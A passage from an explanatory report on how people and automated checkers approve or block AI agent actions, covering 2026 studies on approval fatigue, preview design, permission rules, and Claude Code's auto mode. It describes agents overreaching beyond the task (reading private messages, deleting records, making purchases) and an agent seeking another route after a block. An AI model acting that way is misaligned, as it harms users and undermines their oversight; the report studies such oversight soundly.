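People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% with automated review and 39.6% with self-written rules. After statistical adjustment, people with self-written rules blocked 20 percentage points less than those who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points).

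This table shows how often people approved each overreaching action when a prompt asked them about it:

| Action | Decided on every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
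| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The rules did little to protect people because 114 of the 140 were set to "ask". Those rules sent 199 overreaching actions back to the participants, who approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of them without hindering the task, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. Participants had to set that rule without knowing which actions it would cover.

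It isn't clear why people with rules approved more of what they saw. They saw only the actions that their own rules had sent back, so the approval rates aren't fairly comparable. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, but the results were similar without them.

Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Someone who lets the agent call the airport may be glad of the help, even though the task didn't include a call. That explanation is less convincing for the permanent deletion of a timesheet, which about a third of the people in the first two groups approved. But the timesheet was fictional, and people may be more careful with their own records.

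### Does a more detailed prompt help?

An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it does. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file named "report.csv", then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is right and the file name looks normal, but the problem lies in the earlier copying step.

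The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them one of four displays. Every volunteer judged 12 requests involving email and calendars, online documents, and purchasing. Six of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
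| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact call, the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoices, the statement of the consequence began, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It didn't label the request forbidden, so the volunteer still had to compare it with the instruction.

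Most of the improvement came from adding information. Approvals of bad requests were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description. Organizing the same facts around the consequence was associated with a further drop of about 8 points, but the 95% interval runs from 20 points fewer to 4 points more, so the true effect could be zero. The study had only 20 people per display, too few to determine whether the reorganization helped.

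Volunteers took about twice as long per decision with the two detailed displays, and they rejected slightly more good requests. Even with the best display, they approved about a quarter of the bad requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved seven of 30 with the log and seven of 30 with the consequence statement. One sentence may be too short to explain a chain like that.

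The unpaid volunteers came from social media communities and judged invented scenarios. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and had not registered it in advance.

### Faster checking and higher confidence

Organizing information better doesn't always help people find more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows a log of its steps with screenshots.

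In one task in the opening study, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one, and only three of the participants noticed.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarizing the log. People spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People used each summary on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

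The final study compared the original log with a new display built around the list of requirements and assumptions. Each participant used both displays and saw two correct and two wrong answers in each display. Participants who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the original log. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the log, a difference of two answers out of 48.

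The whole gain came from two correct answers that participants no longer rejected. The study's figures imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. When they missed an error, however, they were more confident with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the old one.

These averages are rough because they come from 11 missed errors per display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the new display's green check marks may have contributed to the higher confidence. The display put a check mark next to each requirement that the agent had met according to its own log, so the mark was wrong whenever the log was. A preview of contact merges could cause the same problem by putting a check mark next to "same person" whenever the agent classified two contacts as a match.

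*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which people also missed errors while feeling highly confident. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each and a coding agent to help. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions.

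Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with usable results (39%). For 34 of the 43 faults they failed to fix, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done. They fixed more faults in the second half (51%, up from 28%), but their confidence hardly changed.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better guide to whether they had fixed the fault, but only when compared with their own usual rating. Of the 16 people who fixed one hidden fault and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they fixed. People also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the fault, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This doesn't prove that taking longer helps, because fixing a fault also takes time.

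Hossain and colleagues found that confidence matched accuracy better with more detailed displays. They measured this with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where confidence runs from 0 to 1 and the outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The score, where lower is better, was 0.210 with the short description and 0.143 with the consequence statement.

Most of that improvement probably came from volunteers making better decisions, not from knowing better which decisions were right. Suppose everyone made the right decision with probability a and always stated a as their confidence. Their expected score would be a(1 − a). Accuracy was 68.3% with the short description and 80.8% with the consequence statement, which gives expected scores of 0.217 and 0.155. The real scores are only slightly better than these, so the volunteers' confidence gave little indication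 of which of their decisions were wrong.

Feeling in control is also an unreliable sign that a user has caught the bad changes. Participants in all three of Yan's groups reported high control, including the group with rules, which blocked the least overreach. A user who feels sure about all 150 merges may still have missed the bad merge of the Kellers.

### Is it fatigue?

Approval fatigue is the most common explanation for careless approvals, and there is good evidence that it exists. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test fits this explanation well. But Anthropic's article doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt was placed at random, so some of the fall could come from differences between testers with long and short sessions.

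People also describe the effect in themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

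These answers describe habits rather than measure what people catch, and people may overstate how careful they are. The survey does suggest that attention isn't equally low for every request, since 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete data or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. A contact merge writes and deletes data, but it won't seem unexpected because the user asked for it.

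Many people turn off frequent prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Zhong and colleagues conclude from their reports that frequent, uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything.

But fatigue can't explain most of the misses. Even early in a session, about 83% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made only 12 decisions, and those who saw the short description still approved more than half of the bad requests.

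Yan's results also suggest that modestly cutting prompts doesn't solve the problem. People with automated review saw ten prompts instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, but they blocked no more overreach than people who saw every action. A session of 18 prompts may be too short to cause much fatigue, so a reduction from 300 prompts to ten could have a larger effect.

### Is it that people can't read the prompts?

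Unreadable prompts are probably part of the problem. The text of a command may not show its effects, and volunteers in the experiment with four displays did better when they saw more than a short description. But people can understand an action without asking whether it was part of the task. Every prompt in Yan's study was easy to read, and people who decided on every action still approved 40% of the overreach.

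*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, shows that people can review finished work carefully and still approve requests for permission without close review. Of the developers who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among other developers, 67% said so, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The actions included reading secret files, accessing personal data and running destructive commands.

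One encouraging result is that developers who inspect diffs of the agent's code were less likely to approve four types of action without close review: reading sensitive files, accessing personal or other protected data, changing the settings of live systems, and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Cautious people may also be more likely to read both diffs and prompts. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and it measured people's reported habits rather than whether they caught errors.

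Warning people about problems may not help much. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about a problem probably doesn't make people careless, but any caution it added clearly didn't offset the other differences between the two groups.

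### Is it that the work looks reasonable?

People often accept a result because the steps that led to it make sense. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, one participant accepted a wrong answer because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Others accepted wrong answers because the display contained supporting evidence for everything they could think of. Participants caught the smallest share of errors with the flowchart, which put the most emphasis on the agent's steps.

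The experiment with hidden programming faults gives the most detailed picture of how this happens. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests, so most of them were not simply clicking through. The checks went wrong at different points:

- In 23 cases, the participant did only a general check, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code.
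- In five, they tested a risk that was relevant to the task but had nothing to do with the fault.
- In five, their test produced evidence of the fault, but they didn't recognize it.
- In four, they recognized the fault but didn't manage to fix it.

In one task, the agent's code calculated a customer's balance but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. To choose that test, the participant had to think about how the code might mishandle refunds.

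Opening a merged contact and seeing a name, a number and an email address is a similarly general check, and the Keller merge would pass it. Comparing the two birthdays would expose the mistake, but a user has no reason to compare them unless they suspect that the records belong to different people. If the preview shows both birthdays, the user doesn't have to think of comparing them.

Seeing an agent fail can make people more suspicious, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If the effect is real, a user who spots one bad merge might check the next one closely, then relax after a few good ones.

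No experiment has independently varied the number of prompts, their readability and the plausibility of the work to separate these explanations. On present evidence, fatigue makes detection worse over time, but too many people miss errors at the start for it to be the main cause. Missing information explains more of the misses, since adding it reduced bad approvals within a single experiment. The remaining misses seem to occur largely because people check whether the work looks normal instead of looking for a specific way it could be wrong.

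### Why the detection rates can't be ranked

It would be easy to put these results in order and conclude that people are worst at reading commands and best at reading consequence statements. The table shows why that would be a mistake:

| Experiment | What people checked | Share that was bad | Share of bad items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands in a coding session | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
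| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with hidden faults | Two of six tasks | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | Answers found on the web | Half | 54% with either display |
| Yan, deciding on every action | Everyday actions in plain language | Seven of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Requests that might break an instruction | Half | 45.0% to 75.8%, depending on the display |

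"Bad" means something different in each row: a dangerous command, a programming fault, a wrong fact, an action nobody requested or a breach of an explicit instruction. "Caught" also varies, since participants in the programming study had to fix the fault, while those in the other studies only had to reject something. Even within the programming study, the share of hidden faults that people fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another.

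How often bad items appear also matters, because people who see one good request after another learn to expect the next one to be good. Half of the requests in the study with four displays were bad, so participants had a reason to keep looking. The paper warns that habit becomes the main danger when violations are rare. In the address book, only two of the 150 merges (1.3%) are bad.

A detection rate also means little without the false alarm rate, since someone who rejects everything catches every bad change. With the consequence statement, volunteers caught 75.8% of bad requests and rejected 14.2% of good ones. If both rates held for the address book, the user would reject about 21 of the 148 good merges and have a 57% chance of catching both bad ones (0.758 × 0.758, if the two catches are independent). Someone who sees mostly good merges would probably reject a smaller share of both good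 and bad ones.

Comparisons within one experiment are much more reliable, because the people and tasks are similar. They support the conclusion that more information reduces bad approvals, but not any particular estimate of how many bad merges a user would catch.

### What is known about checking personal records

No published experiment seems to have directly compared diffs with summaries for changes to people's contacts, calendars or photos. The study with four displays included email and calendar requests, but the displays showed proposed actions and their history, not lists of old and new values.

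The closest evidence on viewing an AI model's edits comes from programming. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), participants could see how an edit changed the program, its output and the state of the on-screen controls. They still found it easy to miss subtle differences between what they had requested and what they got. One participant described the burden of having to go back and confirm the result even when it looked "somewhat close". Showing people a change in several ways therefore doesn't guarantee that they will notice what is wrong with it.

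Research on record linkage, the task of deciding which records in one or more collections belong to the same person, is closer to the Keller problem. Programs handle the easy pairs and leave the difficult ones to people. *Increasing Transparent and Accountable Use of Data* (2019) describes a display that shows two records side by side, field by field. To protect privacy, it hides the values at first and lets the reviewer reveal them as needed. A partly revealed field shows some characters and masks others, depending on how the two values differ.

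Hiding information in this way doesn't necessarily cause many more mistakes. According to *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure* (2024), masking had little effect on the error rate in an earlier study that revealed values step by step. In another, the effect was moderate and depended on how much people could see. But *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk* reports that experiments with this kind of display suggest decisions can get worse when privacy limits are too strict.

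These results offer some support for previews that emphasize differences instead of printing every value. For the Kellers, the important differences are "Jr." and the birthdays, which a user could judge without reading the shared email address. But people doing record linkage know their job is to decide whether two records match, whereas a user clearing out duplicates has already delegated that decision to the agent and may assume it was right.

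Record linkage also doesn't test whether people notice lost information. The two entries with the allergy note belong to the same friend, so a reviewer who answered "same person" would be correct, but the note would still disappear.

Evidence on that problem comes from medicine, where AI systems draft notes of appointments for clinicians to check. *For the record*, a review of this research, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Human checking can therefore work well, and much better than it did in most of the agent experiments. However, clinicians have the advantage of knowing what happened at the appointment. Editing each draft also took them an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations.

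According to the same review, omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reader has to notice that something is absent. The missing allergy note is one such omission. A list of lost values would make it visible, but nobody seems to have tested how many users would read the entry for the note and stop the merge.

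## How much detail is enough, and when should the agent ask at all?

A preview is adequate if a user who reads it could tell whether the change is acceptable. What counts as acceptable depends on the user. One person may be happy to have a friend's old work number deleted, while another may still need it.

A preview can be accurate or complete and still be inadequate. The agent's summary of the Keller merge is accurate but doesn't reveal the loss. Listing all 2,400 values in the 300 records would be complete, but the list is too long for most people to read closely. The test therefore has to assume that people will read only a realistic amount, because otherwise the full list would pass.

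A developer can apply much of this test without recruiting users. They can take a merge the user would accept, alter it so that the user would refuse it, and produce a preview of each version. If the two previews are identical, the design fails. If they differ, the developer still needs to test experimentally whether people notice the difference.

### A single edit

For one edit, the test calls for six pieces of information. Without any one of them, a good change and a bad one can look the same:

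| What the preview shows | Two changes that would look the same without it |
|---|---|
| Target | Deleting a contact from your own address book, or from one you share with your family |
| Old value | Replacing a disconnected phone number, or the only one that works |
| New value | Moving a meeting to 14:00, or to 4:00 |
| Losses | Merging a friend's two records with her allergy note, or without it |
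| Outside consequences | Moving a meeting silently, or emailing six guests about it |
| Undo | Putting a photo in the trash for 30 days, or deleting it permanently |

An adequate preview can be short. For a simple edit, it could read "Ana Costa, personal account: phone changes from 555-0110 to 555-0119. Nothing else changes and nobody is notified. You can undo this until January 4."

The consequence display tested by Hossain and colleagues also repeats the user's original instruction word for word, so that the user doesn't have to remember it when judging the action. It links each claim to the recorded events that support it and is designed to show where evidence is missing. Volunteers answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly with this display, compared with 57.1% with a short description. They also rated its workload higher, at an average of 43.0 out of 100 compared with 27.3.

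### Many edits at once

Showing all six pieces of information for each of 150 merges would produce a list that few people would read closely. A bulk preview needs totals, groups of similar changes, and the exceptions at the top. For the address book, it might look like this:

- **Total:** 150 merges, turning 300 contacts into 150. No messages sent.
- **Check these 9:** the two records have different birthdays or name suffixes, or a note would be lost.
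- **29 merges** drop an old phone number or postal address.
- **112 merges** lose nothing.

The total helps the user catch mistakes of scale. A user who expected about 150 duplicates would stop at a total of 600. The groups let the user make one decision about many changes that raise the same question, such as whether old phone numbers matter. The exceptions come first because the user's attention may fade further down the list.

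A program should choose the exceptions by fixed rules, because the agent wouldn't list a merge it wrongly considers correct. If the rules leave out a field such as nicknames, a merge that erases a nickname would appear among the 112 that supposedly lose nothing. So the user needs to be able to open any merge in any group and see the full before-and-after view.

Sorting also makes the two bad merges much easier to find, because they make up 22% of the 9 exceptions but only 1.3% of all 150 merges.

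### When asking is worth the interruption

Even an adequate preview takes time to read, so an agent shouldn't necessarily stop for every change. Let p be the chance that a change is wrong, L the loss if a wrong change goes ahead, d the chance that the user catches the error, and c the loss from interrupting the user.

If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user catches a share d of the bad changes, so the expected loss falls to p × L × (1 − d), but the user also pays c. Asking is worthwhile when the reduction in loss exceeds the cost:

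p × L × d > c

Suppose p is 1%, L is $500 and c is $0.50, which is a minute of someone's time at $30 an hour. These values are only illustrative, but the detection rates in the table come from experiments:

| Source of the detection rate | d | Benefit of asking | Worth $0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.25 | No |
| Anthropic, all testers | 13.6% | $0.68 | Yes |
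| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | $2.25 | Yes |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence display | 75.8% | $3.79 | Yes |

With these values, asking is worthwhile only if the user catches more than 10% of bad changes. The same prompt can therefore be worth showing early in a session but not later, if the user's catch rate has fallen below 10%.

A clearer preview raises d, but it can also raise c. Volunteers took about twice as long per decision with the consequence display as with the short description. If the cost rises in proportion, from $0.50 to about $1.02, the net benefit per prompt still grows from $1.75 to $2.77. But if only one change in 1,000 is wrong, the benefit before cost falls to about $0.23 for the short description and $0.38 for the consequence display, so neither prompt is worth its cost.

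The formula also shows why sorting helps. For the nine exceptions, p is 22%, so asking is worthwhile even if the user is very inattentive. For the 112 merges that lose nothing, p might be as low as 0.01%. The expected loss would then be 5 cents per merge, so even a user who caught every error would save less than the 50 cents each interruption costs.

### What the formula leaves out

Users also reject good changes. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers rejected 8.3% of good requests with the short description and 14.2% with the consequence display. If each wrong rejection costs $5 to fix, that adds about $0.41 and $0.70, respectively, to the cost of a prompt. The consequence display is still the better choice here, but it wouldn't be if wrong rejections were expensive enough.

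Each prompt takes time and can also make later prompts less effective, which is a reason to avoid unnecessary ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches everything for the first 25 requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer had to approve all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When an AI model's risk scores limited the requests to 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. These results depend on the assumed fatigue, so they don't establish the best rate of requests for real people.

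Someone also has to estimate p and L. The idea of weighing a question's expected benefit against the burden of asking it dates to work on the value of information by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026). In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models make this calculation in tasks such as booking flights, and the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules. But *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) found that agents using its adaptation of the method chose less valuable questions than agents with a fixed limit on interruptions per session. That comparison covers one threshold and three GPT models.

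An agent's own estimate of p is least useful when the agent is confidently wrong, as it is about the Kellers. Their conflicting birthdays are a better signal than the agent's estimate.

L should include losses to other people, such as a son whose relatives can no longer find his number. The formula also leaves out the value of consent itself. A person may want to decide whether an email goes out in their name even if the agent would write it perfectly.

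Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, offer some evidence of this. They gave 20 computer science undergraduates five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files and send email. After each task, the students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, from 1 to 5:

| Task | Wanted the agent to ask | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline among mixed files | 2.85 | 3.90 |
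| Write and send an email to a professor | 4.65 | 3.10 |
| Compare three internship offers | 2.50 | 3.95 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 2.55 | 3.85 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 2.40 | 3.80 |

The students mostly accepted the unprompted file search, though several were concerned that the agent had read unrelated financial documents. All 20 objected to the email going out without a check, and 18 wanted a preview. The agent hadn't exceeded its instructions, since sending the email was part of the task. Most students thought the email itself was adequate or good, so the researchers call their dissatisfaction "delegation regret".

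The email is only partial evidence that consent has value in itself. It had the lowest success rating of the five tasks (3.70), and one student wanted to review it for a practical reason, in case context needed adding or removing. The schedule task is a better example. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them, even though the file was harmless. All the students came from one university, and they reported preferences rather than choosing between systems. In Yan's experiment, people who chose to be asked then approved most of the overreach they saw, so people who want a prompt don't necessarily use it well.

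### Asking about everything

A harness that requests approval for every action can't let a dangerous one skip review by misjudging which actions matter. On a short task, this adds little time. Participants in Yan's study who reviewed all 18 actions took 142 seconds on average, 22 seconds more than those whose automated reviewer showed them ten, and they blocked slightly more overreach.

For the address book, by contrast, 300 prompts at $0.50 each would cost $150 of the user's time. Constant prompts can also lead users to write rules that stop the agent from asking at all. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules to allow shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any code.

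*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so they haven't necessarily stopped supervising it. Interrupting works if the user can keep up with the agent, but an agent sending 300 writes may be too fast to follow.

### Asking only about risky or irreversible actions

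This policy saves the user's attention for actions with a large L. According to *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), Shavit and colleagues recommend human approval for consequential or irreversible actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests logging low-risk steps and checking them afterward, and previewing high-impact ones such as payments, deletions and messages to other people.

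The student study partly supports this approach. Students wanted to approve the email, which was irreversible and visible to someone else, much more than the submission check, which the researchers had classed as higher-stakes. But in the submission check, the agent only identified a file and left the final step to the student. The tasks differed in too many ways to show whether irreversibility, visibility or something else explains the preference.

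The policy works only if the harness can recognize a risky action. Yan tested a language model that classifies tools by type of action, using their names, descriptions and inputs. He then simulated a rule blocking each type. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools that should have been blocked, and stopped 4% of those that should have been allowed. When it classified ten difficult tools repeatedly, its labels for five of them changed between runs.

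People may also disagree about what is risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes. The cautious one rated 45 of the 125 actions safe, while the pragmatic one rated 87 safe. Real reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones.

Everyday edits are the hardest to classify. Updating a contact sounds minor, and users can restore a deleted contact for a while, so a rule based on the type of action could let the agent erase the allergy note without asking. A rule based on the result, such as "ask if any note would disappear", would catch it.

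### Staging the work and reviewing it once

Staging lets the user judge all 150 finished merges with a single interruption, which is much better than approving 300 separate writes. But the agent may do a lot of wasted work before that review.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied that waste in *When Should Users Check?* They are a different team from the one that tested agents on hidden dangers such as the spa booking. They first watched eight people use commercial agents, and seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, people typically went back to the beginning, looked for the first mistake, explained the correction and waited for the agent to redo the steps after it.

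The researchers turned this pattern into a model that schedules checks to minimize the expected total time. If each step has probability a of being correct, the probability that all n steps are correct is aⁿ. Waiting longer between checks means fewer checks, but it makes it more likely that the user will have to search through the steps and redo some of them. The model calculates the expected time for every possible schedule, working backward from the last step, and selects the schedule with the shortest time.

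They then tested the schedules on 48 people, using a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each task had 8 to 16 steps, with an assumed accuracy of 87.5% to 93% per step, so the agent had about a one-in-three chance of finishing without a mistake. Participants took an average of 228.9 seconds with checks during the task, 13.5% less than the 264.7 seconds they took with a check only at the end. Thirty-nine of the 48 (81%) preferred the checks during the task.

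The benefit depended on when the agent went wrong. Checks during the task cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% to it when the mistake came late. The study's design favored frequent checks, because six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake. It measured only time, so it didn't account for the greater harm of some mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person. The researchers suggest that future systems require checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

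Most of the address book merges don't depend on one another, so stopping halfway would save little. But the matching rule affects every merge. A user who checks the rule and the first few results could catch a repeated mistake before the agent makes it 150 times, then leave the other merges for the final review.

### Relying on undo

If the user can easily reverse a mistake, L may be too small to justify a prompt. For reversible actions, Yan suggests either a short countdown during which the user can cancel or an option to undo the action afterward. Both require almost nothing from the user when the agent is right.

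But the user can only undo a mistake they notice. Suppose reversing a bad merge costs $5, while an unnoticed mistake costs $500. If the user has a 90% chance of noticing that a father's and son's contacts have merged, the expected loss is 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $500, or $54.50. If the user has only a 5% chance of noticing a missing allergy note, the expected loss is about $475. With p at 1% and a detection rate of 59.6%, a prompt about the contacts would be worth $0.32 and a prompt about the note $2.83. If each prompt costs $0.50, undo is the better policy for the Kellers' contacts, but prompting is better for the note.

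These numbers are made up, but they show why undo suits noticeable mistakes better than silent losses.

### Letting a second model review

An AI model can check every action without getting tired or interrupting the user. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026, and Anthropic extended it to most Claude apps in October. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

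In the original design described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read data without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, where programmers can review the changes in their version history. For most other actions, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether the user has authorized the action. The model doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user gets approval prompts again.

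The strongest evidence for auto mode is Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, in which the testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode stopped 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence because the percentages depend on which sessions the systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and serious harm occurred in six of them. If the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all six harmful ones in each mode,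 the rates would be 6% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe.

Users also chose their own mode at the time, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm. All the data is from Claude Code, so it doesn't show how well auto mode protects a calendar or an address book in other Claude apps.

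Auto mode missed more in Anthropic's earlier evaluation, where it allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, but blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In the cases it missed, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checks in three products on tasks such as deleting old files. The checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of authorized actions.

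Those miss rates partly reflect missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule to delete only the user's own files. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the checks approved between 8% and 26% of the same 132 actions and blocked no more than 3% of authorized ones. In 384 new runs with the rules stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions. Stating the limits of a task takes the user one sentence, and it appears to help more than using a stronger checking model, which didn't consistently reduce the misses.

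Even a clear rule may not prevent the loss of the allergy note. Yang and colleagues report that Claude Code's check reads tool calls but not their results. If checks in other apps work the same way, they wouldn't read the note in the deleted record, so they would need the diff just as a person does.

Another kind of automated reviewer predicts what a particular user would decide. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, trained one on the choices of 205 people about sharing data with an assistant. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the roughly one quarter of cases where it was most confident. The study tested only decisions about data access, so its results don't show whether a model could predict which merges a user would accept.

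### Combining the policies

These policies work best in combination, because each suits a different kind of mistake. Hossain and colleagues propose that a program block clear violations and send uncertain cases to a person. Their program tracks where data came from. With it, one agent broke the user's instructions in 5% of test runs instead of 43%, and another did so in 6% instead of 48%. But when the program lacked part of the record and blocked everything uncertain, agents completed only 77% of the legitimate tasks. Asking the user about the uncertain cases could have let agents complete some of the rest.

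For the address book, the agent could ask the user to confirm the matching rule, then stage the merges. The user would decide on the nine exceptions one by one and on the other two groups as a whole. Including the matching rule, that makes 12 decisions instead of 300. These decisions take more thought, but even at $1.50 each they would cost $18 instead of $150. Before emailing a contact to ask which number is current, the agent would need the user's separate approval.

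## What do products and laws require an agent to show?

Google and Microsoft both document a full preview for an outgoing email or a new meeting. For changes to existing data, such as a contact or a file, the main assistants' documentation describes much less, and none of it mentions a list of old and new values. The laws that come closest to requiring such a list cover payments and purchases, not edits to personal data.

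### What the main assistants display

In September 2026, Google announced that its assistant, Gemini, could send emails and schedule meetings from inside Docs, Chat and other apps. According to Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026), Gemini first shows an "interactive preview card", where the user can review and edit the details before confirming.

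A card like this can show everything the user needs to judge an email, because the text, recipients and attachments are all new. If the agent moves an existing meeting, the user also needs to see the old time and who will be notified. Google doesn't say in its announcement whether the card shows either.

Microsoft makes a similar distinction in Copilot Cowork, an agent that works with mail, calendars and files. Microsoft says the approval dialog shows a "rich preview" for some actions, such as a draft email, a Teams message or a meeting. For other actions, it shows a summary of what Cowork plans to do. Medium- and high-risk requests also carry a risk label, and the user can select "Show parameters" to see the technical details.

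Those details are probably close to the tool call, so in the Kellers' case they would omit the son's phone number. Microsoft tells users that Cowork "shows you exactly what it plans to do", but a preview can describe an action accurately without showing what the action would destroy.

One exception is Outlook mail rules, which sort or delete incoming messages automatically. For these, Cowork shows a detailed card explaining what the rule will do. A rule can affect thousands of future messages, so it makes sense to explain its effect as well as its settings.

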